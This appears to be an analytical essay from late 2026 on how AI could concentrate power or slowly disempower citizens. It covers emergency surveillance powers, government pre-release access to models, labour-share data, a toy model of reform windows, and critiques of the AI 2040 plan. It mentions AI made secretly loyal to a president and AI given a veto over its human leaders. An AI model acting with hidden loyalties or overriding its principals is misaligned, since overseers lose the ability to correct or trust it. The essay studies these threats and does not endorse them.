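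2. **Emergency powers.** A cyberattack shuts down hospitals. The legislature lets the government link phone, bank and police records and search them with AI. The attack was real and the measure is popular. The law has no end date.
3. **Weakened oversight.** Auditors ask to see the instructions the AI follows, and the government replies that they are a security secret. Judges can still rule against an agency, but they depend on the agency's own AI for a record of what it did. Legislators have too few staff to check the analysis they receive.
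4. **Elections.** Opposition parties still campaign, but the government knows their plans in advance. AI searches their donors' tax returns for small offences and never looks as closely at the president's friends. If the opposition wins anyway, the president alleges fraud and tells the agencies to wait for an investigation. There are no longer enough officials or police officers to refuse.

Each of the first three steps has an ordinary justification, and many of its supporters may be sincere. The early part of the route also resembles recent history. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* cites research finding that elected leaders who weaken the checks on their own power now do more damage to democracies than military coups do. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) adds that AI makes mass surveillance much cheaper and less labour-intensive, though it does not create authoritarian practices. In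 1989, East Germany's secret police watched about 16 million people using about 91,000 full-time staff and many more informants, any of whom could hesitate or talk.

A government can get far along this route and still lose power. Poland's Law and Justice party brought the constitutional court and public television under its influence after 2015, but it lost its majority in the October 2023 election and left office that December. Until AI does the work of the officials and police who would enforce an election result, the route leads to unfair elections, which are bad but reversible. Whether it leads to lasting power depends mostly on the fourth step.

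Legislators could interrupt this process much earlier. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) recommends sunset clauses that automatically end emergency AI systems, independent boards that can revoke permission for them, and mandatory public reports on how the state uses AI. In the invented example, an end date in the emergency law would force a new vote every year or two, but if the president's party had a safe majority, it could renew the powers each time. A board that could switch the system off would be a stronger check, as long as the president could not replace its members.

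### American access to new models since June 2026

The United States government now sees some of the most advanced AI models before the public does. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026), a June 2026 executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order says it does not require a licence.

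Companies have had less choice than this suggests. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare concludes that this amounts to a licensing system.

There is a good case for giving the government early access to new models. A model may be able to find security holes in software that hospitals and power companies use, and it is better to learn this before anyone can misuse it. Companies test their own models, but they also want to release them before their rivals do. Intelligence agencies know about threats that companies don't. Early access also helps the government keep the companies in check. If nonplus is right that a company trying to take power alone would probably fail because its government would notice,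 such a company would be more dangerous if the government knew nothing about new models.

But early access can also increase the power of the executive branch. Officials who can delay a product worth billions of dollars have leverage over its maker, and could use it to ask for favours unrelated to safety. The cases Lawfare describes do not show that anyone has done so. To rule it out, outsiders would need to know how officials choose which models to delay and who in government can use a model during the 30 days.

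Much of that is still secret. As of early November, the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026). Some secrecy is reasonable, since a published list of security holes would help criminals. But the rules for delaying a model and the number of models delayed would be of little use to a hacker.

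The companies' other commitments do not fill this gap. On 29 September, the heads of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" document at the White House, which President Trump also signed. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) criticises the document for leaving audits to the companies' boards and naming no public authority to receive reports or impose penalties. The public therefore learns little from the inspections that the government and the companies themselves can carry out.

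This partly resembles the weakened oversight in the invented example, but the differences are large. Thirty days is a short lead when models improve gradually, human officials run the programme, and Congress could pass a law at any time requiring regular reports.

### Rivals, courts and open models

Most powerful people would lose if a tiny group took over, so they have reasons to prevent it. A president who makes the civil service's AI personally loyal also creates a tool for the next president, who may be an enemy. Davidson and colleagues cite George Washington and most of his successors, who chose not to seek a third term, as evidence that leaders sometimes accept limits for the sake of a precedent. Worry about successors is a strong motive for leaders who expect to leave office, but a weak one for those who expect to stay for good.

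Competition between AI companies helps if governments make use of it. Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that no single company could disable or subvert all of them. But the number of suppliers can be misleading. Suppose a country could undo a seizure of power in three ways: the courts could order the agencies to stop, the legislature could cut off their money, or the army could refuse to help. If all three institutions run on the same company's cloud service, that company could block all three. If the army uses a different company's service, plotters would need both companies. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* treats this as a "hitting-set" problem, which means finding the smallest group that could block every path to recovery. The larger that group is, the safer the country.

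Rivalry between states is a less reliable check on power. A second powerful country can stop the first from dominating the world, but fear of that country is also the usual argument for merging companies and cutting back on oversight. In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, by Kokotajlo and colleagues, competition with China leads the president to put most American computing power under one committee.

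Courts have no army, so they depend on officials to carry out their rulings. *Extreme power concentration: a map and research directions*, a LessWrong post by a member of EuroSafeAI, points out that democracies prevent coups mainly through legitimacy, professional norms and many separate points where someone can say no. These protections all depend on a plotter needing many people's help. The post suggests replacing some of this protection, for example with AI that follows the law even when its operator objects, and with rules that require several institutions to approve a drastic action.

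The other branches also need good AI of their own. In a December 2025 interview with Qureshi for 80,000 Hours, Hadshar said she was excited about giving several branches of government access to the best systems. In *AI and democracy*, Page (2026) expects citizens to use AI to check politicians' claims against the evidence and their past statements, which now takes time and expertise. This would make lying riskier for a government that still had to win votes, but it would do little to restrain one that could ignore election results.

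Open models, which anyone can download and run, make it harder for a few companies to keep AI to themselves. Davidson and colleagues reported that each year the cost of developing the best models was rising about 2.5 times, while the computing power needed to reach a given level was falling threefold. Groups with less money could therefore often match a leading model one or two years later. In a slow takeoff, a parliament or newspaper with two-year-old AI might still be able to understand what the government was doing.

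Control of AI hardware is much more concentrated than control of AI models. Stead and Hobbs report that NVIDIA had 83 per cent of the AI chip market in the first quarter of 2026, that Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced semiconductors, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. A small newspaper can use a free copy of a model to analyse a budget, but running millions of copies, as a government or a large company could, requires data centres that very few organisations own. A government can also order those organisations to refuse a customer.

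## Whether a slow pace gives people time to respond

People who expect institutions to cope with a slow AI transition have in mind something like Parliament's regulation of Britain's cotton mills, which took 45 years. The first laws to protect children in the mills, passed in 1802 and 1819, mostly failed. They left enforcement to local magistrates, and many mill owners ignored them. Parliament appointed paid inspectors in 1833, and in 1847 it limited the working day of women and teenagers to ten hours. An AI transition of a few months would be too short for a process like this.

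### What a slow pace makes possible

A slow transition would give voters more chances to act. Americans elect a new House of Representatives every two years, so a transition lasting fourteen years would include about seven House elections, while one lasting seventeen months might include none. According to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026), the American midterms of November 2026 "swung partly on a backlash to the rapid AI buildout".

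A slow change also hurts some people before others, which gives the rest a warning. If translators lose their bargaining power five years before accountants do, the accountants can press for protection while employers still need them. Governments can learn from one another in a similar way. Germany began compulsory social insurance in 1883, and British ministers studied it before introducing their own scheme in 1911. When the United States followed with Social Security in 1935, it had fifty years of results to look at.

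Resistance also takes time to organise. A union has to recruit members and save money before it can threaten a strike. Hollywood's screenwriters already had a union when they struck over pay and AI in 2023, and they still needed 148 days to win an agreement. Jedlička points out that AI threatens many highly skilled workers, who may be better placed to organise than the workers displaced by earlier machines.

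The argument that a slow pace gives people time to respond is a good one, and history supports much of it. But the campaign for shorter hours could take decades and still succeed because mill owners needed their workers as much in 1847 as in 1802. In the slow AI scenarios, people become less useful every year, so a reform that would have passed in the fifth year might fail in the fifteenth.

### Why people might let the time pass

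Each step towards dependence on AI can be an improvement. Suppose a benefits office lets AI draft its decisions, and waiting times fall from six weeks to two. The next year AI approves the simple claims on its own. Later the office stops replacing caseworkers who retire and spends the savings on higher benefits. Anyone who compares each step with the year before has little reason to object. No one ever votes to make the office dependent on AI, but after ten years it may have nobody left who could decide a difficult claim without it.

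People sometimes reverse changes of this kind. Many schools let pupils bring smartphones to class in the 2010s, and a growing number of countries have since banned them. These bans were easy to introduce because teachers still knew how to teach without phones. The benefits office would have to train a new generation of caseworkers before it could reverse its own change.

Governments tend to deal with emergencies before slow problems. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* argues that this habit could cause gradual disempowerment. A government has to respond to a cyberattack on hospitals within days, but it can keep postponing action on a slow fall in the number of officials who can check an AI system's advice. If AI also chooses the news that holds people's attention, governments spend even more on emergencies and less on preventing them. Experts in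 prevention then leave, and officials rely more on AI and get less practice at making decisions themselves.

The paper's author, Subramanyam Sahoo, describes this loss with an equation. Let C be people's ability to question and change what AI recommends to a government, and D the share of decisions the government delegates to AI. Then

next year's C = C × (1 − 0.08 × D − 0.09),

where the 0.09 applies only if people leave their ability unused. A government that delegated half its decisions and got no practice at making them itself would lose 13 per cent of its ability each year, and half of it in five years.

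In Sahoo's simulations, people's ability to respond passes the point of no return after about 18 years. Public registers for challenging AI decisions and a guaranteed minimum of attention to long-term problems delay that to 25 years or a little more. Prevention budgets that politicians cannot divert in an emergency delay it to about 38. The ability recovers only with a larger package of measures, which also reserves some decisions for human deliberation and stops companies from buying political influence.

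The finding that ordinary fixes only delay the loss of ability comes mostly from the equation, which has no term for hiring or training. Ability therefore never grows, and steady delegation eventually takes it below any limit. Real governments do rebuild lost skills. Britain had handed most of its government computing to contractors by the 2000s, and from 2011 it hired programmers to take some of that work back. It could do this because private companies were still training programmers, and if AI had replaced programmers everywhere, the government would have found nobody to hire.

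Sahoo's historical evidence is weak. Sahoo reports that American federal spending on prevention, adjusted for inflation, fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, and from 86 to 52 per cent of all federal spending. Those percentages can't be right, because the government spent about $2.7 trillion in 2007 and $150 billion is less than 6 per cent of that. The fall in dollars fits the argument, but it depends on which programmes Sahoo counted as prevention.

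Sahoo points out that some fixes only look effective. A register of challenges to official decisions could reassure people that someone is listening, even if AI reviews the challenges and almost none succeed. Officials could guard against this by publishing how many decisions they changed in response to challenges.

The pace of AI progress also matters less than whether oversight keeps up with it. Sienicki and Sienicki compare the growth of AI's abilities with the growth of society's ability to monitor and interrupt AI systems. If AI's abilities grow faster, the gap widens even when both grow slowly. They add that a widening gap may still be safe, that a constant one may already be dangerous, and that there is no agreed way to measure either AI's abilities or society's. If oversight gets worse, as it does in Sahoo's model, even AI that had stopped improving would become harder to control.

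### A toy model of the time available

A toy model with invented numbers makes the value of a slow pace easier to see. It uses labour's share of national income as a stand-in for people's leverage. The share starts at 60 per cent and shrinks at a constant rate k, so after t years it is

0.60 × e⁻ᵏᵗ.

Suppose people can force through a major reform only while the share is above 30 per cent. The window for reform then lasts

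ln(0.60 / 0.30) / k, or about 0.693 / k years.

The window is about 14 years at k = 0.05, when the share shrinks by about 5 per cent a year, and about 17 months at k = 0.5.

Nobody knows what the real minimum is, or whether there is one. The length of the window depends heavily on it:

| Labour share that reform requires | Window at k = 0.05 | Window at k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.6 years | 4 months |
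| 40% | 8.1 years | 10 months |
| 30% | 13.9 years | 17 months |
| 20% | 22.0 years | 26 months |

A pace ten times slower makes every window for responding ten times longer. But at the slow pace, raising the minimum from 30 to 50 per cent still shortens the window from fourteen years to four.

If a reform that stops the fall completely takes eight years from the first campaign to a law in force, then at the slow pace it takes effect when the share is 40 per cent. The share stays there, and people keep enough leverage to defend the law. At the fast pace, the law comes more than six years after the window has closed. Even at the slow pace, a campaign that took sixteen years would still be too late, because the share would already have fallen to 27 per cent. A reform that only halves the rate of decline from the eighth year moves the end of the window from year 14 to about year 20, but people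 still lose their leverage unless they pass a stronger reform in those extra six years.

A reform can also help people without slowing the fall in labour's share of income. A basic income introduced in year 8 might make most people better off, but it would not make their work more necessary. Labour's share would keep falling, and after year 14 people would depend on payments they no longer had the power to protect. A slow pace changes the outcome only if people use the extra time to restore their leverage, either by keeping their work necessary or by gaining some other hold over those who control AI.

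Labour's share is a crude measure of people's leverage, since retired people earn no wages but still vote, and leverage could also drop suddenly when a government automates its army. The model also assumes that reformers start work at once, but a slow decline gives people less reason to hurry even though it gives them more time. At k = 0.05, the share falls by less than three percentage points in the first year, which people could mistake for an ordinary fluctuation. At k = 0.5, it falls by 24 points, which would be obvious.

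### Resistance that starts early

In the toy model, people do nothing until someone adds a reform by hand. Jedlička's complaint that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues leave out conflict applies to it too. His August 2026 critique describes several ways in which people's reactions to AI could change the course of events:

- People act on what they believe about AI, whether or not they are right. A false rumour can ruin a sound bank if enough customers withdraw their money.
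- Rival groups may form. Jedlička imagines "AI-loyalists", whose jobs and investments depend on the industry, opposing "anti-AI radicals", who have lost work or independence because of it.
- Early political choices can last. Britain's Gauge Act of 1846 settled a commercial fight over the width of railway tracks, and early decisions about open and closed AI models may be similarly hard to undo.
- People often push back when they feel that something is taking away their freedom. Others may become attached to AI companions and defend them.

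Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the point when people's reactions to the AI they expect become strong enough to redirect AI development. Warnings about harm from AI could then help prevent that harm.

Events in 2026 partly fit the idea that people respond to what they expect AI to do. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, told an audience at Yale in November that there had been "relatively little displacement" of workers so far, Reuters reported, yet the backlash had already affected an election. In AP-NORC's October 2026 poll, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 64 per cent of American adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and 8 per cent said too slowly. If people respond this early, they may begin reforms while they still have most of their leverage.

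Polls show what people want, though, not whether they have the leverage to get it. People risk nothing by telling a pollster that AI is moving too fast, and they may mean very different things by it, such as fear for their jobs or dislike of data centres. The midterms are better evidence because an election can remove people from office. They show that voters still have some leverage, but not that voters will use it to protect their future leverage. If Congress responded only by blocking data centres in unhappy districts, workers elsewhere would be just as easy to replace.

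The critique applies most strongly to Kasirzadeh's scenario, in which AI has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of jobs by 2040 but riots begin only after the blackouts. It is hard to believe that so many people would wait that long. Kulveit and colleagues offer the partial answer that an automated security force could contain a revolt, but this requires the force to be automated before a revolt begins. Jedlička notes that they mention the idea only in passing.

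In two other slow scenarios, which Jedlička doesn't examine, people resist but still lose their influence. In Christiano's, populist movements sense that something is wrong but cannot tell what to attack. In Laine's, public pressure protects people's salaries but not their leverage, and many of them end up in ceremonial jobs.

Jedlička's historical examples also come from societies that needed their workers. In the Swing Riots of 1830, English farm labourers broke threshing machines. The government hanged 19 people and transported about 500 to Australia. Jedlička accepts that such protests often had little lasting direct effect. Their indirect effect may have been larger. In *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution* (2015), the economists Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck found that places near the riots were more likely to elect supporters of parliamentary reform the following year. But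 farmers still needed the labourers at harvest time, and the government needed human soldiers to restore order.

He concedes that a government might strengthen the existing order by suppressing an uprising, and that some paths could still end in disempowerment. If he is right, a smooth slide into powerlessness is less likely, but a society could also become powerless after years of strikes and riots.

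### Beginners, wages and labour's share

The clearest sign that AI may be replacing people is in the employment of young workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records covering millions of American workers up to June 2026. It finds that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI was 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with employment of the same age group in less exposed occupations. The November 2025 version, with data up to September 2025, put the gap at 16 per cent.

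There was no comparable gap among experienced workers, and the researchers found no widespread job losses across the economy. Firms mostly cut back on hiring young people rather than dismissing them. The decline was largest in occupations where AI mainly does people's tasks for them, while employment was steady or rising in those where it mainly helps them work.

Replacing staff from the bottom up would look like this at first, but the study cannot show that AI caused it. The gap shrinks when the researchers account for education, and part of it appeared before generative AI. It is also larger in these payroll records than in national surveys. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) used one such survey and found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, compared with older graduates or young people without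 degrees. The result held when the researchers included people who said they wanted a job but were not counted in the official unemployment figures. Both studies could be right, because a graduate who can't find work as a programmer may take a job in a shop.

Employers can more easily ignore young people they no longer need to hire, so those people may have lost some leverage. The same firms still depend on their experienced staff, who could strike. Neither study measures whether a strike would be less effective than five years ago, which would test the loss of leverage more directly.

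Labour's share of income has been falling for much longer. According to Reuters, it stayed between 60 and 65 per cent from the Second World War until early this century. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports a record low in *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) uses a different measure and reports that 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which American workers received less than half of gross domestic income.

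The bureau's data imply very different values of k in the toy model depending on the period. The table uses a 1960 peak of 66.2 per cent from Phillips (2026), *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, and a figure of 54.6 per cent for the second quarter of 2025 from Fortune.

| Period | Average fall per year | Time from 52.8% to 30% at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1960 to early 2026 | 0.3% | About 180 years |
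| Early 2000 to mid-2026 | 0.7% | About 80 years |
| Third quarter of 2025 to third quarter of 2026 | 1.6% | About 35 years |
| Second quarter of 2025 to second quarter of 2026 | 3.3% | About 17 years |

The last two periods overlap by nine months, yet one rate is twice the other, so a single year's rate is a poor guide. The bureau also revises its estimates. Recruiting Headlines' *Q1 2026 Productivity and Costs Release* gave a share of 54.1 per cent for the first quarter of 2026, which the bureau later lowered to 53.7 per cent.

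AI probably explains little of the long decline in workers' share of income. GDN Online lists weaker unions and globalisation among the causes, and International Business Times' *American Workers Are Getting The Smallest Share Of Economic Output* (2026) adds changes in how statisticians record business income. In *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (2026), Roytburg reports that the economist Gregory Daco thinks the recent productivity gains predate AI. Jedlička observes that what people blame for layoffs may affect politics more than the true cause, so a decline that AI did not cause could still lead to laws about AI.

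The long decline in labour's share is also a test of whether a slow pace is enough for people to respond. Anyone could follow the decline in official statistics, and Americans voted in thirteen congressional elections between early 2000 and mid-2026, but labour's share did not recover. If weaker unions caused part of the fall, workers had lost some of their leverage before AI could do much of their work. But many voters may not have minded, because a smaller share of a growing economy can still mean higher pay.

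Recent wages are an example of this. Recruiting Headlines reports that real hourly compensation in the first quarter of 2026 was 1.4 per cent higher than a year earlier, but 0.5 per cent lower than in the previous quarter. Output per hour grew by 2.9 per cent over the year, about twice as fast as pay. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) found that output rose by 1.7 per cent in the second quarter while hours worked rose by only 0.3 per cent, and suggested early effects of AI as one possible reason.

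Pay is a better measure of how well off workers are than of how much leverage they have. A firm could keep raising wages for the workers it still needs while their number shrinks. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that occupations exposed to AI were adjusting through employment rather than base pay, so anyone who watched only wages would miss the change.

### When ability grows faster than use

AI's ability to do paid work has grown much faster than its visible effect on jobs. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often the results are at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5 per cent. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21 per cent for two other recent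 models.

AI can now complete a large minority of the freelance projects in the index to a professional standard. The index doesn't measure how many clients have stopped hiring freelancers, and freelance projects are easier to hand over to AI than jobs that depend on knowing an organisation and its people. But freelancers may already have to accept lower prices because their clients could use AI instead, so people can lose bargaining power while they still have work.

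The lag between ability and use supports those who expect AI to spread slowly, but it could also mislead people about how much time they have, because k may not stay constant. Suppose labour's share falls by only about 1 per cent a year for ten years while firms hesitate, and then at k = 0.5 once they reorganise. The share is still 54 per cent after ten years, but it drops below 30 per cent in another 14 months. People would have had more than eleven years to respond, but for nearly all of that time they would have had little reason to protest.

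### Whether people can still judge for themselves

People can respond in time only if they understand what is happening to them. Sharma and colleagues made the largest attempt so far to measure whether AI weakens this understanding, using 1.5 million Claude conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. One AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest on a four-level scale. In a separate check, more than 95 per cent of the stronger model's ratings were within one level of a human's.

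Severe potential for someone to form false beliefs appeared in 0.076 per cent of the conversations. Signs that someone had actually adopted a distorted belief appeared in 0.048 per cent, and signs that someone had acted against their own values in 0.018 per cent. The last two rates are probably too low, because a person who regrets following Claude's advice may never tell Claude. At a hundred million conversations a day, a rate of 0.076 per cent would mean about 76,000 severe cases daily.

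The risk varied a lot by subject. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, as did about 5 per cent of those about society and culture. The rate was below 1 per cent in software development, which made up about 40 per cent of use.

These rates cover one company's chatbot during one week, and they don't measure how much leverage people have. By the study's standard, even a prisoner can be empowered if she understands her position and acts on her values. The rates could therefore be low even if people had lost much of their political influence. High rates in conversations about politics would be more worrying, because people who let AI decide what they think about public affairs might not notice that they were losing political influence.

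## What optimistic slow scenarios assume about accountability

Anyone who predicts that institutions will adapt to AI still has to explain why the people in charge would answer to everyone else. Five questions bring this out:

1. Who decides?
2. Who can remove them?
3. Where does people's income come from?
4. What does it cost rulers to ignore people?
5. What could reverse a bad turn?

### Supervising AI as a job

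In *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "a tool that we can and should remain in control of", and argue that keeping control requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. They compare AI to factory machines, which took over most of the heavy work while people moved to running, monitoring and repairing them. They expect a growing share of jobs to consist of telling AI what to do and checking that it does it. People would not have to approve every action, because they could borrow methods from other fields, such as circuit breakers that stop a system when something goes wrong, or access rules that give a program only the permissions it needs.

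On this view, firms, public bodies and their regulators decide how to use AI, and most people live on wages. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this because poorly controlled AI makes expensive mistakes, which gives firms a commercial motive to keep people in control. Regulators can strengthen that motive. The prediction also implies an answer to the fourth question, though they don't state it: an employer who ignored the people supervising its AI would risk a strike by staff it could not replace.

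The optimistic scenarios do not estimate how many people would be needed to supervise AI. Suppose one supervisor can oversee AI that does the work of fifty people. A firm with 1,000 staff would then need only 20 to maintain its output, and would need all 1,000 only if its output grew fifty-fold. Those 20 might have more leverage than before, but the other 980 would have none at that firm. Supervisors also have leverage only if their employer needs their supervision. The office workers in Laine's scenario supervise AI, but their employers could do without them.

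Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if AI is a normal technology, rising inequality, concentrated power, mass surveillance and democratic backsliding are much more important risks than a machine takeover. They compare this view with Kasirzadeh's distinction between sudden and accumulating catastrophes, but her account relies partly on attackers, whereas they worry about where capitalism is already heading. They expect the harm to be extremely serious but probably not existential.

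Their remedies include stronger safety nets, compensation for people who lose out because of automation, and taxes on AI companies to support journalism and the arts. They also want governments to protect the free press and fair labour markets, so that society can recover from harms it fails to prevent. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few trusted developers, partly because that would itself concentrate power.

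Narayanan and Kapoor explain fairly well what could reverse a bad turn, as long as the government wants to reverse it. A government that benefited from a weak press would have little reason to follow their advice. They argue that people can control AI, but mostly assume that people will go on controlling their governments. They don't explain how voters would remove a government that used AI to entrench itself.

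Their later writing narrows this gap a little. In the September 2025 guide, they stress that "normal" does not mean harmless or predictable. In the joint article with Lifland and colleagues, both camps agree that AI companies should be more transparent, that governments need to understand the industry better, and that today's AI should not make important decisions or control critical systems. These measures would help people question those in charge, which is one part of accountability, but not remove them.

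### Who owns the defences

In *My response to AI 2027* (July 2025), Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues that the AI 2027 forecast gives the attacking AI enormous new powers while everyone else's defences hardly improve. He thinks that by the time an AI could design a deadly virus, cities could have better air filters, sensors that detect new pathogens early, and more secure software. People could also use their own AI to help them resist manipulation.

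Buterin wants the AI that protects people from manipulation to run on their own devices and work for them. He also wants countries and cities to have defences that don't all depend on one superpower. He distrusts safety plans in which one well-meaning country or company gets far ahead and protects the rest of the world, because nobody could resist it if its intentions changed.

Ownership matters more for some of these tools than for others. An air filter protects everyone in the room, whoever owns it. An update from its developer could turn a personal AI against its user, unless the user can inspect and refuse the update. Anti-drone weapons might protect a city from invaders, but not from the police who operate them. Most households and many small countries couldn't build such systems, so they would need open designs and someone willing to sell them the hardware.

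Buterin's argument for spreading the means of defence is also an argument for accountability. But his reply is about surviving an attack, and he doesn't discuss how people would earn a living or how voters would remove a bad government. He also doesn't propose an institution that would keep the defences widely distributed.

### A deal between two governments

The AI Futures Project released *AI 2040: Plan A* on 9 July 2026, calling it "what we think should happen, not what will happen". In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to prevent AI from rapidly improving itself. AI reaches the level of the best human experts in the mid-2030s, and governments pause development there. Superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. This is a slow takeoff, although the economy nearly doubles every year.

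The two governments do not have to trust each other. According to Astral Codex Ten, they trace an estimated 98.5 per cent of existing AI chips and move them to licensed data centres, which each side lets the other inspect. They also control who receives new chips. If the deal breaks down, each country can destroy the data centres the other has built since the deal began. Kokotajlo described two ways to do this in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview recorded in late July 2026. Each side could hold a kill switch for the other's machines, or each could build its data centres in a third country, such as Mongolia for the American ones and Canada for the Chinese ones.

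Each country regulates its own companies, but the United States and China have to agree on what is too dangerous. In the scenario's 2031 example, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning while people use it. Chinese regulators approve, but American regulators object. The US president calls Xi Jinping, and after bargaining and shouting, Xi agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too. Generally, governments ban whatever a "majority of nations (weighted by bargaining clout)" considers unsafe. Alexander describes the other countries as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers".

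American voters could remove their president at the next election, but Chinese citizens could not remove Xi, and people in Kenya or Brazil could not remove either leader.

An outside critic argues in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* that the plan lacks the main thing international agreements provide, a way to settle disputes other than by strength. The critic doubts that this is an oversight, because any tie-breaking rule that suited Washington would probably be unacceptable to Beijing. One of the scenario's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to include and would gladly adopt a better system, but that even the loose version improves on the present race. That is a reasonable defence of the plan against the alternatives, but the plan still gives ordinary people no way to hold the negotiators accountable.

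The threat to destroy data centres would also make the deal harder for voters to reject. Kokotajlo points out that countries have more reason to keep the deal every year, because they would lose more if it broke down, and he counts this as protection against war. But a party that campaigned to leave in 2036 would be asking voters to give up seven years of new data centres and much of the income that depended on them.

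### Public research and dozens of companies

The plan's strongest safeguard is "total research transparency". Companies keep their customers' conversations private but publish what happens in the data centres where they train AI, including their training methods and the values they try to instil. *Total research transparency would be nice* describes this as the main way the countries decide what to regulate. Publishing this research also lets rivals copy advances, so AI Futures Project expects dozens of companies around the world to catch up with the leaders.

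Kokotajlo compares this to ingredient labels on food. If a researcher found that a company's AI favoured the company, outsiders could look at the training records and judge whether the bias was deliberate. The same records could expose a president who had secretly told developers to make AI loyal to him in a constitutional crisis. This directly addresses the secret loyalties that worry Davidson and colleagues. Neither Narayanan and Kapoor nor Buterin, in his reply, offers anything as specific.

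Exposing a plot doesn't necessarily stop it. When the interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, asked Kokotajlo whether full openness would be enough against a president who wanted to become a dictator, he answered, "Oh, I don't think it's enough." He considers openness and the spread of AI the most important measures to get right first, and would add honest AI advisers for voters and a ban on AI that is extremely good at persuasion. He thinks people with good advisers could more easily notice that they were losing power "and then act to stop it". He doesn't explain what they would do if the president ignored them.

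Some of the plan's tools could help either voters or leaders. In the scenario, companies invent reliable lie detectors in the mid-2030s, and voters press politicians to answer questions under them. Kokotajlo accepts that leaders could instead have used the machines to find and remove potential whistleblowers. He opposes a ban because governments might then build lie detectors in secret. He hopes many independent companies will offer the tests, so that voters can choose a tester they trust.

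Having dozens of companies is also less of a safeguard when they all need chips and the two governments decide who may have them. A reader of the AI Futures Project's launch announcement pointed out that the scenario never considers the American government taking over the AI companies, although the law gives it ways to do so and many voters might approve. The president does something similar in the slowdown ending of AI 2027, and Plan A depends on a later president choosing not to take over the companies.

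The plan's privacy protections have a similar weakness. According to *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, the inspection equipment would make it technically easy for a government to read almost everything people ask AI to do. The plan protects some users by requiring companies to delete their data, but it caps full protection at the equivalent of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips worldwide. A partly protected tier could be a thousand times larger, and a tier with no such protection a million times larger. According to the same critique, a government could also drop the privacy rules and keep the rest of the deal.

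One author answered that Plan A would still work with much more private computing, and that surveillance would be worse under most of the alternatives. A reader then took the objection further, arguing that any plan that spreads power has a nearly identical version in which the governments carrying it out keep the power for themselves, and that they would rationally choose that version. The author replied that concentration comes in degrees, and that a group of governments, some of them real democracies, "is way less bad than a single global dictator". This is true, but the reader's point still holds for anyone who lives outside those democracies.

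### Where the money comes from

By 2036–37 only 8 per cent of Americans still have jobs, 80,000 Hours reports, compared with about six in ten American adults today. Everyone else lives on a "citizens' dividend", which begins in 2033 at $25,000 per person per year and reaches $1.6 million in 2035, according to Astral Codex Ten. Both amounts are adjusted for extreme deflation and tied to the amount of computing power in the world. The payment grows 64-fold in two years, much faster than the economy, so its share of income would have to rise rapidly unless the deflation adjustment explains most of the growth.

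Governments fund the dividend by auctioning permits to build new chips and robots, as *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* explains. They cap the number that can be built because they worry that very rapid growth will destabilise the world. Suppose a robot costs $20,000 to build and will earn its owner $100,000 after running costs. Firms would bid up to $80,000 for a permit to build it. Without the cap, they could build as many robots as they liked, and the permit would be worth nothing.

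The dividend therefore gives citizens a financial reason to defend the slowdown. Companies have the opposite interest, since in the example they would gain up to $80,000 on each robot if the cap disappeared. Citizens may still find it easier to defend this payment than an ordinary tax, because everyone would notice a cut.

Kokotajlo says the cap and the dividend also spread financial power more widely than unrestrained growth would. This could be quite important once the payments grow larger. A person who saved one year's $1.6 million and earned 4 per cent would have $64,000 a year from then on, even if politicians later abolished the dividend, as long as they left private savings alone.

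In the meantime, the government would look a lot like a rentier state. Paying a $25,000 dividend to each of 340 million Americans would cost $8.5 trillion a year, more than the federal government spent on everything in 2025. Almost none of that would come from people's work. Kokotajlo lists job loss among the five main problems of superintelligence because governments have less reason to care about citizens who are "just mouths to feed". He proposes to address this with the dividend, better-informed voters and open research. Together, these make it riskier for an elected government to ignore people, but only while elections can still remove it.

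The plan gives people outside the United States a smaller dividend than Americans. According to a commenter on *Job less utopia macroeconomics in the age of AGI*, the piece does this only because it seemed more plausible. That is an honest forecast of how unequal countries would bargain. It also means that many people's income would depend partly on governments they had never elected.

### Giving AI the last word

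In 2040, once researchers are confident that AI shares human values, governments hand it what Astral Codex Ten calls the "sovereignty layer". Humans keep the "policy layer", so the American president and China's leader still make everyday decisions. But if one of them attempts a coup or tries to launch nuclear missiles for no reason, the AI that controls the missiles refuses.

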